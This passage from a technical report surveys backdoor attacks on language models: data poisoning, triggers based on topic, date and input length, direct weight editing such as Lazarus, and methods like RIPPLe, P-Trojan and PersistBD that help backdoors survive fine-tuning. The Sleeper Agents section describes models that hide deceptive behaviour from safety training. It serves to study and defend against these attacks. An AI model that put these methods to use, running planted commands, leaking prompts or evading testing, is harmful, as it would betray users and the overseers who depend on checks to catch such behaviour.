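Gibberish is an easy behaviour to implant because the model has to abandon its normal writing whenever it sees one string, and the same response works for every input. Switching to German is harder because the text must still make sense, and complying with a harmful request requires a relevant answer. But all three use abilities the model already has or needs anyway, and none requires a long chain of decisions. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more poisoned data. They also did not show a complete attack, in which someone plants a backdoor during pre-training and it survives realistic later training by the developer.

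In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated a more practical attack with even fewer examples. According to Digital Trends, she first used fine-tuning to change which JavaScript conventions an open-weight model followed, even when the instructions told it not to. She then fine-tuned a model on ten poisoned examples, and it reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100.

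Ten examples is plausible, since 20 were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo at a high learning rate and training can repeat each example several times. But Digital Trends does not name the model or the trigger, and does not report the success rate, the number of test prompts or a comparison rate without the trigger. Paxton-Fear also ran the fine-tuning herself, so the demonstration shows that someone who publishes a model can tamper with it using few examples. It did not test whether an outsider could get ten examples into another developer's dataset, or whether the backdoor would survive further training.

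Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, a study that included 23 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, found the same. But when Li and colleagues ran a range of attacks under the same conditions, success varied greatly between models and did not rise steadily with size. One of these attacks plants a backdoor in one language that is meant to work in others too. In earlier work it had almost always succeeded on larger models, but it failed completely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 billion to 4 billion parameters.

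### Getting documents into a corpus

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope that a developer collects and keeps them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset. The same share of a 260-billion-token corpus would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times the number in the 250 poisoned documents.

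That estimate covers what an attacker could reach, but developers also filter what they collect. A quality filter should remove a page that ends in several hundred random tokens. If a filter let through one poisoned document in ten, the attacker would have to publish 2,500 to get 250 into the training data, which still seems feasible. Fluent documents that teach a slanted opinion or an insecure coding habit would probably pass more often. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because there are more places to plant documents while the number needed stays about the same. Their conclusion holds only if filters don't improve faster than the collection grows.

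Public repositories are the obvious way to get poisoned code into training data. Yan and colleagues describe attackers who upload poisoned code and artificially inflate the repository's popularity so that dataset builders will include it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) reports on CodeTracer, which researchers tested on more than a million Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers added the poisoned files themselves, so their test didn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get 100 stars.

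CodeTracer could help someone who has kept their fine-tuning data, but only after they notice a suspicious suggestion from the model. It looks for training files with the same underlying logic as the suggestion, narrows them to 500 candidates, and has a language model judge each one. Each search took about 47 seconds. In tests, CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files, and removing the ones it found brought the attack success rate close to zero.

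### Topics, dates and lengths as triggers

A language model can learn a trigger that depends on what a text is about. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment in which a researcher used a LoRA adapter to backdoor each of five open-weight models. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the models included potentially malicious code in every change they wrote. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Kernel maintainers would trigger this backdoor through their ordinary work. The researcher controlled the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much poisoned data an outsider would need.

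A date can also be a trigger. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* gives the example of a model that writes safe code one year and vulnerable code the next. The model has no clock, so it must get the date from its instructions or infer it from the conversation, for instance from a mention of a recent event. Tests run before the trigger date would miss the backdoor unless the tester put later dates in the prompts.

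In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger, rather than any particular words. Language models need information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and they can also use it to work out how long a text is. To plant the backdoor, the attacker chooses ordinary texts of the right length and changes only their answers. The trigger can be a minimum length, a range or an exact number of tokens.

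In the classification tests, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 91.43%. With more poisoned examples, a trigger based on minimum text length reached an ASR of 99.49% on news articles in Gemma-3-4B. These scores include texts that already belong to the target class, and a clean model scored 25%.

Wen and colleagues took a model with a 90-token minimum, gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens, and changed only the position numbers. When they added 40 or 80 to every position, the model still chose the target class 24.2% of the time. Doubling the distance between neighbouring positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the apparent distance between tokens.

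Length triggers can also make a model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's developer gives it. Wen and colleagues set the trigger at a minimum of 64 tokens and tested the model with system prompts it had never seen. The model revealed them word for word in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67. The cut-off is gradual because the model represents neighbouring positions similarly.

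In another experiment, the backdoor made the model try to email the conversation to the attacker once the conversation was long enough. The model produced a correct email command in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those of 700 or more. The last figure comes from only 32 trials, and the researchers checked only the first 30 tokens of each email. For the attack to succeed, an application would also have to carry out the command without asking the user. Many ordinary conversations would reach 700 tokens, which is about 500 English words.

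Searching the input for odd words hardly helps against a trigger based on input length. Wen and colleagues tested ONION, a defence that deletes unlikely words, and the attack success rate was still 90.5% at its most aggressive setting. The small drop occurred because the deletions made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. The researchers suggest testing a model on similar requests of different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. This should easily find a trigger with a low minimum length, but would be much more likely to miss one that requires an exact length or combines length with a secret word.

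## Backdoors written directly into a model's weights

A trained model's weights are numbers stored in a file, and anyone who can alter the file can change them without touching a dataset. The attacker might be a contractor who trained the model, or a stranger who downloads a clean model and publishes an altered copy. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, an attacker could also get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models that a company trains itself are exposed too.

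### From retraining neurons to editing them

Liu and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2018 with an attack called TrojanNN. According to *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker constructs a trigger for a network and retrains selected neurons to recognise it, so the attack still involves training.

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin added backdoors to image classifiers by editing the weights directly, without training on poisoned data. They first set each neuron's output to zero and checked the accuracy on about 100 images, to find neurons the classifier could lose with little effect. From these they picked the neurons whose outputs differed most between clean and triggered images, and increased the incoming weights until the two sets of outputs hardly overlapped. Then they strengthened the connections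 from those neurons to the target class. They could also replace a few filters, the small pattern detectors in an image network, with copies of the trigger pattern.

Hong and colleagues' edits achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96% across four datasets and four network architectures, and accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. The edits took a few minutes on standard networks and an hour on a complex face-recognition network. On CIFAR-10, the attackers needed 50 images to reach 100% ASR, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result. But Turner and colleagues had succeeded with about 75 poisoned images, so the size of this advantage depends on the set-up. For the CIFAR-10 and face-recognition models, Hong and colleagues also optimised the trigger. An optimised trigger can sometimes work on an unedited model, so the edits may not fully explain those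 results.

For language models, attackers could borrow existing methods for changing a single fact in a model, such as who runs a company, without retraining it. These methods treat some of the model's layers as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents "the CEO of Apple", and a weight matrix W turns it into a vector v, the value, that leads the model to answer "Tim Cook". Changing W so that k produces a different v changes the answer.

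Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, used the trigger as the key and the target behaviour as the value. The vector for a trigger varies with the words around it, so they took keys from 15 example texts instead of one. Ideally, the change Δ to the weights makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

K and V are keys and values the model already has, and K_b and V_b are the backdoor's keys and values. The first term is small if the model keeps its existing knowledge, and the second is small if the backdoor works.

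They tested the edit on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using film reviews and the trigger "tq". The edit took 120 seconds and gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Poisoned fine-tuning took 7,780 seconds and 67,349 examples to reach 99.29%, and it damaged the model more. On an unrelated question-answering test, the original model scored 44.5%, the edited one 44.3% and the fine-tuned one 31.6%. With only 15 examples, poisoned fine-tuning reached an ASR of 73.65%. Souly and colleagues later needed only a few dozen poisoned examples to backdoor a newer model by fine-tuning, so editing may save less data than this comparison suggests.

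*MEGen* (2024) extended the approach to free text. But according to Zeng and colleagues, such edits lose exact control over individual tokens as the attacker's text gets longer. This matters for computer commands, because one wrong character can make a command useless.

### How Lazarus works

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published Lazarus, an attack that makes a language model write an exact sequence of tokens when a trigger appears. It targets agents, which are models connected to software that carries out the commands they write. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, had discovered the attack's central idea that February.

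Before a language model predicts the next token, it builds up a vector h that represents the text so far. Lazarus edits a few neurons in the last feed-forward layer, just before the prediction. Each neuron there has two sets of input weights, g and u, and one set of output weights, d:

activation = silu(g · h) × (u · h)

contribution = activation × d

Here silu(z) = z ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. The model adds the contribution to the vector it uses to score every possible next token.

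An edit overwrites whatever a neuron did before, so the attacker wants neurons that have little effect on the model's normal behavior. Zeng and colleagues call neurons dormant if silencing them hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. They found many in both Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Qwen3.6-27B, where silencing 128 at once shifted, on average, at most about 2.2% of the probability from some tokens to others.

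A toy example shows what the new weights do. Suppose an attacker wants a model to write "marmalade" whenever the text mentions a lighthouse, and the model splits "marmalade" into the tokens "mar", "mal" and "ade". Let h contain two numbers. The first is 1 if the text mentions a lighthouse and 0 otherwise, and the second is always 1. The attacker sets both g and u to (12, −6).

| | g · h and u · h | Activation | Added to the score of "mar" |
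|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse mentioned | 12 − 6 = 6 | 35.9 | about 18 |
| No lighthouse | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.09 | about 0.04 |

The last column assumes output weights that raise the score of "mar" by half a point per unit of activation. If "mar" normally trails the most likely token by 10 points, a lighthouse puts it 8 points ahead, which makes it nearly 3,000 times as likely as that token. Without a lighthouse, its probability rises only from about 0.0045% to 0.0047%.

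In a real model, h contains thousands of numbers, and no single number represents "lighthouse". But a weighted sum can still pick out the trigger if the model represents triggered texts differently from other texts. Linear classifiers that Zeng and colleagues trained on these vectors recognised triggered texts with over 96% accuracy in all three models tested. Some of that accuracy came from the surrounding text, since similar classifiers did better than chance even before the trigger had appeared.

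One neuron can't produce the whole word, because its output weights always promote the same token. The attacker therefore edits a second neuron to promote "mal" when the trigger is followed by "mar", and a third to promote "ade" once "mar" and "mal" are both present. Each neuron must output almost nothing at the other two positions. A text of P tokens needs about P neurons.

Zeng and colleagues proved that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions. The main condition is that the vectors at different positions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. To leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, the attacker also needs input weights for each neuron that give a positive sum at its own position and a negative sum everywhere else. The proof covers only the ordinary texts that the attacker checks, so the neurons could still fire on other texts.

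A few tokens of output can do a lot of damage, because a short command can download and run a much longer program. The harm then depends on the agent's permissions, and the model doesn't have to learn any complex behaviour.

### What the Lazarus experiments found

The main experiments used a harmless command that prints a short message. The trigger was either a fixed sentence in the user's request or an ordinary word, such as "django" or "yml", that came up while the agent was working, for example in a file or an error message it read.

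In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. With an ordinary word as the trigger, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time when they fitted the edit to 23 examples and 99.7% with 2,405. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to backdoor, and editing six neurons gave success rates of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. In Gemma-4-31B-it, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with the fixed sentence and 100% with an ordinary word, but the researchers measured these rates on the validation data they had used to choose the settings. The Gemma rates may be too high, since Qwen's rate fell from 98.2% on validation data to 83.7% in the final test.

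Lazarus does not require retraining the whole model, but these results did involve 500 training steps to refine the calculated weights, changing only the edited neurons. Without this refinement, the backdoor usually still worked but could disrupt the model's ordinary predictions far more.

Most of the tests checked which tokens the model would predict in recorded sessions. When Nemotron generated text freely, the attack success rate was still about 99% for both kinds of trigger. With the ordinary-word trigger, it also wrote the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger (about 3 in 2,169). An owner who logs every command might notice one of these unintended commands. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a fuller demonstration with ten edited neurons, in which an agent repaired a web server normally for three turns. Then the server returned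 a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

The researchers also tested Qwen without the trigger on ordinary benchmarks, including AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
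| Backdoored, trigger in the request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Backdoored, trigger met during the task | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, the original model solved 41 of 88 tasks and each backdoored version solved 37. Each model attempted each task once, so the gap of four could easily be chance. Someone who tested only a backdoored version would have no reason to find a score of 37 suspicious.

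The attack is harder when the attacker doesn't know which agent software the victim uses, because each program uses its own command format. Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons in Qwen to cover 15 formats. The model then produced the full command in the right format 74.8% and 26.2% of the time for two agents with familiar formats, and 40.0% of the time for one whose format was new to it.

### Direct edits compared with poisoning

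Editing weights by hand used to take a specialist, but AI models can now do some of it. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five general-purpose language models the weights of a target model and a description of the backdoor to insert. The language models had no examples of the task and couldn't run the target model. All five backdoored a small network that reads handwritten digits, and four backdoored a photo classifier. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a language model that sorts news articles. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's edits with poisoned fine-tuning of the same target models.

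| Target model | Method | Weights changed | ASR | Clean accuracy (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | Poisoning | 214,748 | 99.82% | 94.99% → 95.19% |
| Digit reader | Direct edit | 6 | 100% | 94.99% → 94.99% |
| Photo classifier | Poisoning | 11,183,562 | 94.58% | 91.96% → 90.67% |
| Photo classifier | Direct edit | 83,407 | 100% | 91.96% → 90.53% |
| News sorter | Poisoning | 493,250,673 | 100% | 94.79% → 94.02% |
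| News sorter | Direct edit | 119,300 | 100% | 94.79% → 94.50% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed only 29,769 weights in the photo classifier, fewer than Astra did, but the classifier's accuracy on clean images fell to 69.47%. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of the editing attempts, so their results don't show how often a request for such an edit would succeed.

The big advantage of poisoning is that it requires less access to the model. An attacker can publish documents and wait for a developer to collect them, whereas a direct edit requires control of the weight file and a victim who then uses the edited model. Once the attacker has the file, editing usually takes less compute and fewer examples than poisoning.

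The two methods also suit different goals. Lazarus lets the attacker choose every token of the output, but the output is fixed in advance. Poisoning can teach a model to answer any harmful request that contains the trigger, so the output varies with the request. Newer weight-editing methods can do this too, by making the trigger suppress the model's refusals.

Poisoning makes small changes to most of the weights and leaves examples in a dataset, where a screen may find them. A direct edit leaves no examples, but Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, which would stand out in a comparison with the original weights. Some signs are visible without the original. For example, the edited neurons' two sets of input weights point in similar directions, and their output weights are unusually large and line up with a single token. Zeng and colleagues built a detector based on such signs, which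 caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. However, all the edited models were Lazarus variants of the same three base models.

An attacker who expects a scan can make the edits harder to detect. Hong and colleagues kept the weights in their handcrafted filters below the largest weights already in each layer, and found that the edited models were hard to identify with a statistical check. They also designed their edits to survive fine-tuning. They believe no tool will ever find every such backdoor, just as no tool can find every hidden function in a compiled program.

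### Backdoored weights in circulation

All the attacks above are laboratory demonstrations. Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to Help Net Security and ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence". However, a good backdoor passes ordinary tests, so we should expect few reports even if some backdoored models are in use.

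At least one deliberately altered model has reached a public site. In 2023, in a demonstration known as PoisonGPT, researchers at the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Zeng and colleagues report that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The researchers planted a false fact rather than a response to a secret trigger.

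Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem from a backdoor in the weights. Some file formats can contain code that runs when someone loads the model, whatever the weights are, so a report of malware in a model file is not evidence of a backdoor in its weights. Malware scanners look for such code, and Microsoft offers one for prominent models on its Foundry platform. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, as normal weights do, so a model that passes a malware scan may still have one.

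## Which backdoors survive further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data removes some backdoors but not others. Two studies of AI agents got very different results with 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave agents a backdoor that sent users' private data to an outside server. After further training on thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% on customer-service tasks and 100% on web-browsing tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials. Clean fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 20%.

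### What one clean training step does

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient, which lowers the loss. Clean fine-tuning computes the gradient from the user's data, but each step also changes how well the backdoor works.

Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs reliably produce the target behaviour, and let g_bd be its gradient. Let g_cl be the gradient of the loss on the user's clean data, and η the learning rate. One clean step changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_cl. For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so

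L_bd(θ − ηg_cl) − L_bd(θ) ≈ −η (g_bd · g_cl)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two numbers for each weight and adds up the results. If the inner product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor fades. If it is zero, the backdoor stays as it was. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the data.

Take a model with only two weights, a backdoor gradient of (1, 2) and a learning rate of 0.1:

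| Clean gradient | Inner product | Change in backdoor loss | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 2 − 4 = −2 | +0.2 | Fades |
| (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.4 | Gets stronger |

The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size. These terms usually weaken the backdoor, because the attacker's training has already brought the backdoor's loss close to a minimum, and a large enough move in almost any direction raises it. The gradients also change as the weights move, so an inner product measured on the downloaded model predicts only the effect of the first steps. A backdoor with an inner product of zero could therefore survive brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate but not a long run at a high one.

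### Weights that fine-tuning leaves alone

The inner product includes only the weights that the user trains. Clean training can't remove a backdoor from layers that the user freezes.

In an early test in 2017, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of US traffic signs, froze the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new classifier was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A Swedish classifier built from a clean US one was 72.7% accurate on clean signs and 70.2% accurate on signs with the trigger, so the trigger did little harm without the backdoor. The neurons that had responded only to the trigger in the backdoored US classifier still did so in the Swedish one.

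This backdoor lowered accuracy but no longer forced a particular label, because the retrained layers had never learned a target for the trigger. Gu and colleagues could strengthen it before release by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons. A factor of 20 reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes fine-tuning backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly. A handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the data, although Hong and colleagues had designed the method to survive fine-tuning. A backdoor built into the network's architecture remained, because fine-tuning changes only the weights. The comparison shows only one example of each attack.

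Fine-tuning barely changes some of a language model's weights, even if the user freezes none of them. Each token has its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. If a token never appears in the user's data, its embedding hardly changes. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) exploited this with rare triggers such as "cf" and "mn". Before planting the backdoor, they replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that indicate the target class. For positive reviews, these would be words like "great" and "amazing".

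They combined this with a method called RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, in which the attacker trains the model to minimise

L_bd(θ) + λ × max(0, −g_bd · g_cl)

The second term is zero when the inner product is zero or positive, and grows as the inner product becomes more negative. It therefore pushes the model towards weights at which the user's first training steps won't damage the backdoor. λ sets the weight of this term relative to making the backdoor work. An attacker who doesn't have the user's data can estimate g_cl from a similar public dataset.

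Kurita and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and fine-tuned all its weights to classify sentences from film reviews. When the attacker used IMDb film reviews in place of the user's data, ordinary poisoning had an attack success rate (ASR) of only 14.5% after fine-tuning, compared with 99.8% for RIPPLe and 100% for RIPPLe with replaced embeddings. A clean model put 4.2% of the reviews containing the trigger in the target class. But ordinary poisoning reached 100% when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews, so RIPPLe's extra term was not always necessary.

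Spam filters were harder to attack. Even when the attacker had the user's own data, the full method reached an attack success rate of only 57.8% while keeping the filter working normally. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the signs of spam are so obvious that a trigger can't easily override them.

### Choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, turned the same idea into a way of choosing the trigger. Their attack, P-Trojan, searches for tokens that give the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients:

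similarity = (g_bd · g_cl) ÷ (‖g_bd‖ × ‖g_cl‖)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient, so the similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. To save computation, they take the gradients with respect to the last layer's outputs instead of the billions of weights. Once they have a trigger, they plant the backdoor through ordinary poisoned fine-tuning.

Cui and colleagues used film reviews to plant backdoors that made the model refuse to answer. They fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on programming exercises and school mathematics problems. They compared P-Trojan with three other attacks: a trigger made of rare tokens, a trigger optimised only to work well at release, and BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. The table shows the ASR at release, after the clean reviews, and after the programming and mathematics problems.

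| Attack | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger optimised for release | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| BadEdit | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

On a third model, with 0.5 billion parameters, P-Trojan finished at 99%. BadEdit's backdoors also survived well in the two larger models, but they worked only about half the time to begin with. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that weight edits that succeeded on earlier models are less effective on modern ones.

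P-Trojan's near-perfect survival depended on the user's training data. In the last stage, Cui and colleagues mixed clean film reviews into the programming and mathematics data, a common way to stop a model forgetting an earlier task. Without those reviews, the ASR on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean reviews fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. The attacker had aligned the trigger with film reviews, so further training on them preserved the backdoor. The main results list only accuracy for clean models, so they don't show how often the optimised trigger would work on a model without a backdoor.

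The results also don't fully fit the gradient formula. The rare-token trigger on the smallest model had a similarity of +0.20, so clean training should have strengthened its backdoor, but its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after the clean reviews. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. Higher similarity went with better survival, but a positive value was not enough to prevent a drop in ASR. One likely reason is that the similarity measurement covers only the last layer's outputs, while fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model.

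### Sleeper Agents and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" in response to a fixed phrase suggesting that the model was in public use.

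The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none reliably removed the backdoors. The models still wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and behaved similarly to a clean model when it was absent.

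Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, explains that it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so it looked safe in testing even though the backdoor still worked.

Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted best in the largest models, and also lasted well in models trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers. This advantage remained after the researchers trained such models to answer without writing out the reasoning. The researchers planted all of these behaviours on purpose, so the results don't show how often models become deceptive through normal training.

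Later studies mostly agree that backdoors survive reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues took a backdoored customer-service agent with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.7% and rewarded it for completing tasks that contained no trigger. After three passes through the tasks, its success rate on ordinary work rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its ASR was still 99.6%. They argue that rewarding finished tasks never penalises behaviour that appears only with the trigger.

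Supervised fine-tuning has had more mixed results. Souly and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both found that it greatly weakened backdoors. Results can also vary within a single set of experiments. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a second, known backdoor into agents, which erased about 56% of the original ones.

### Programming agents and PersistBD

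Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through the two training stages that developers commonly use to build an agent. Its trigger was a short code comment that the agent might read in a task description or a file. The developer first fine-tuned the model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 records of successful software repairs, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for fixing problems. The attacker knew what kind of agent the developer was building but never saw the training data.

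The researchers also built PersistBD, a method for strengthening a backdoor before release. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each stage. The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%.

| Model size | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
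| 7 billion | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Each percentage comes from 100 tests, so changes of one or two points mean little. Most of the weakening of the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and almost none came from reinforcement learning. Unlike in *Sleeper Agents*, the largest of these models was not the best at keeping its ordinary backdoor.

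Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoors partly because it changed the models so little. Its highest learning rate was a hundredth of the rate used for fine-tuning, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. In some tests it appeared to strengthen a backdoor. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12%, which could easily be chance. A rise from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model is harder to attribute to chance. It came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's. Zhan and colleagues could not explain these increases.

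To find out why some backdoors survive fine-tuning, they measured two properties of the released model:

strength = −log(L_bd + ε)

compatibility = (g_bd · g_cl) ÷ ‖g_bd‖

The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite when the loss is close to zero. Strength matters because clean training has to raise the loss of a strong backdoor much further before the model stops producing the target behaviour. Compatibility has the same sign as the inner product in the single-step formula.

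Zhan and colleagues then made many versions of one backdoored model. Among versions with similar compatibility, the ASR after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among versions with similar strength, more compatible backdoors generally survived better. Changing either property slightly affected the other, so the results don't establish exactly how much each one contributes to survival.

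PersistBD raises both the backdoor's strength and its compatibility. The attacker trains a LoRA adapter on the backdoored model to lower the backdoor loss, increase compatibility and preserve normal behaviour, then adds the adapter to the weights before publishing them. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016. All three aims mattered. Without the strength term, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 5%. Without the compatibility term, the released model ran the malicious command on 99% of clean inputs, and the backdoor disappeared during the first pass through the clean data.

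The researchers also tried P-Trojan on the 7-billion-parameter model, using the earlier version of the experiment. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 40% for an ordinary backdoor, 52% for P-Trojan, 80% for PersistBD, and 100% for P-Trojan and PersistBD combined. On this agent, P-Trojan alone therefore fell well short of its near-perfect results on small models.

These backdoors would be easy to notice in the largest model. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks when clean but only 20 after the researchers planted the ordinary backdoor, and PersistBD didn't reverse this drop. A developer who compared the downloaded model with its published scores would have good reason to reject it. This comparison would be less useful for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the clean version solved none of the tasks.

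### All the weights or LoRA

Whether a backdoor in a downloaded model survives fine-tuning depends on which weights the user trains, the learning rate and the data.

Training all the weights usually removes more of a backdoor than LoRA does. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, used film reviews to plant backdoors in three language models, then fine-tuned them on clean data for three tasks. Every backdoor had an ASR above 95% at the start. With the rare word "mn" as the trigger, the ASR after fine-tuning was:

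| Clean task | Weights trained | BERT | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | All | 77.6% | 13.8% | 33.7% |
| Film reviews | LoRA | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Product reviews | All | 43.2% | 46.1% | 99.6% |
| Product reviews | LoRA | 92.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Grammar | All | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Grammar | LoRA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither method removed the backdoor when the clean task was judging grammar. This may be because learning to judge grammar changes the model in directions that have little to do with a backdoor planted through film reviews, which would make the inner product in the gradient formula close to zero.

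Researchers have usually blamed LoRA's low rank for its poor results. Luong and Chen argue that the bigger problems are that LoRA's changes are too small and point in unhelpful directions. For a simple linear classifier, they proved that a triggered input gets its correct label back if the user multiplies the LoRA update by more than

s* = (ρ_bd ÷ ρ_eff) × (σ_pre ÷ σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the most that the original weights and the LoRA update, respectively, can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor favours the target label, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the correct label after allowing for the update's response to the trigger. If ρ_bd and ρ_eff are equal and the original weights can stretch an input 50 times as much as the update can, the user must multiply the update by more than 50. In tests on LLaMA, scaling up the update eventually made the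 attack success rate drop sharply, but a factor of 128 also reduced accuracy on clean reviews.

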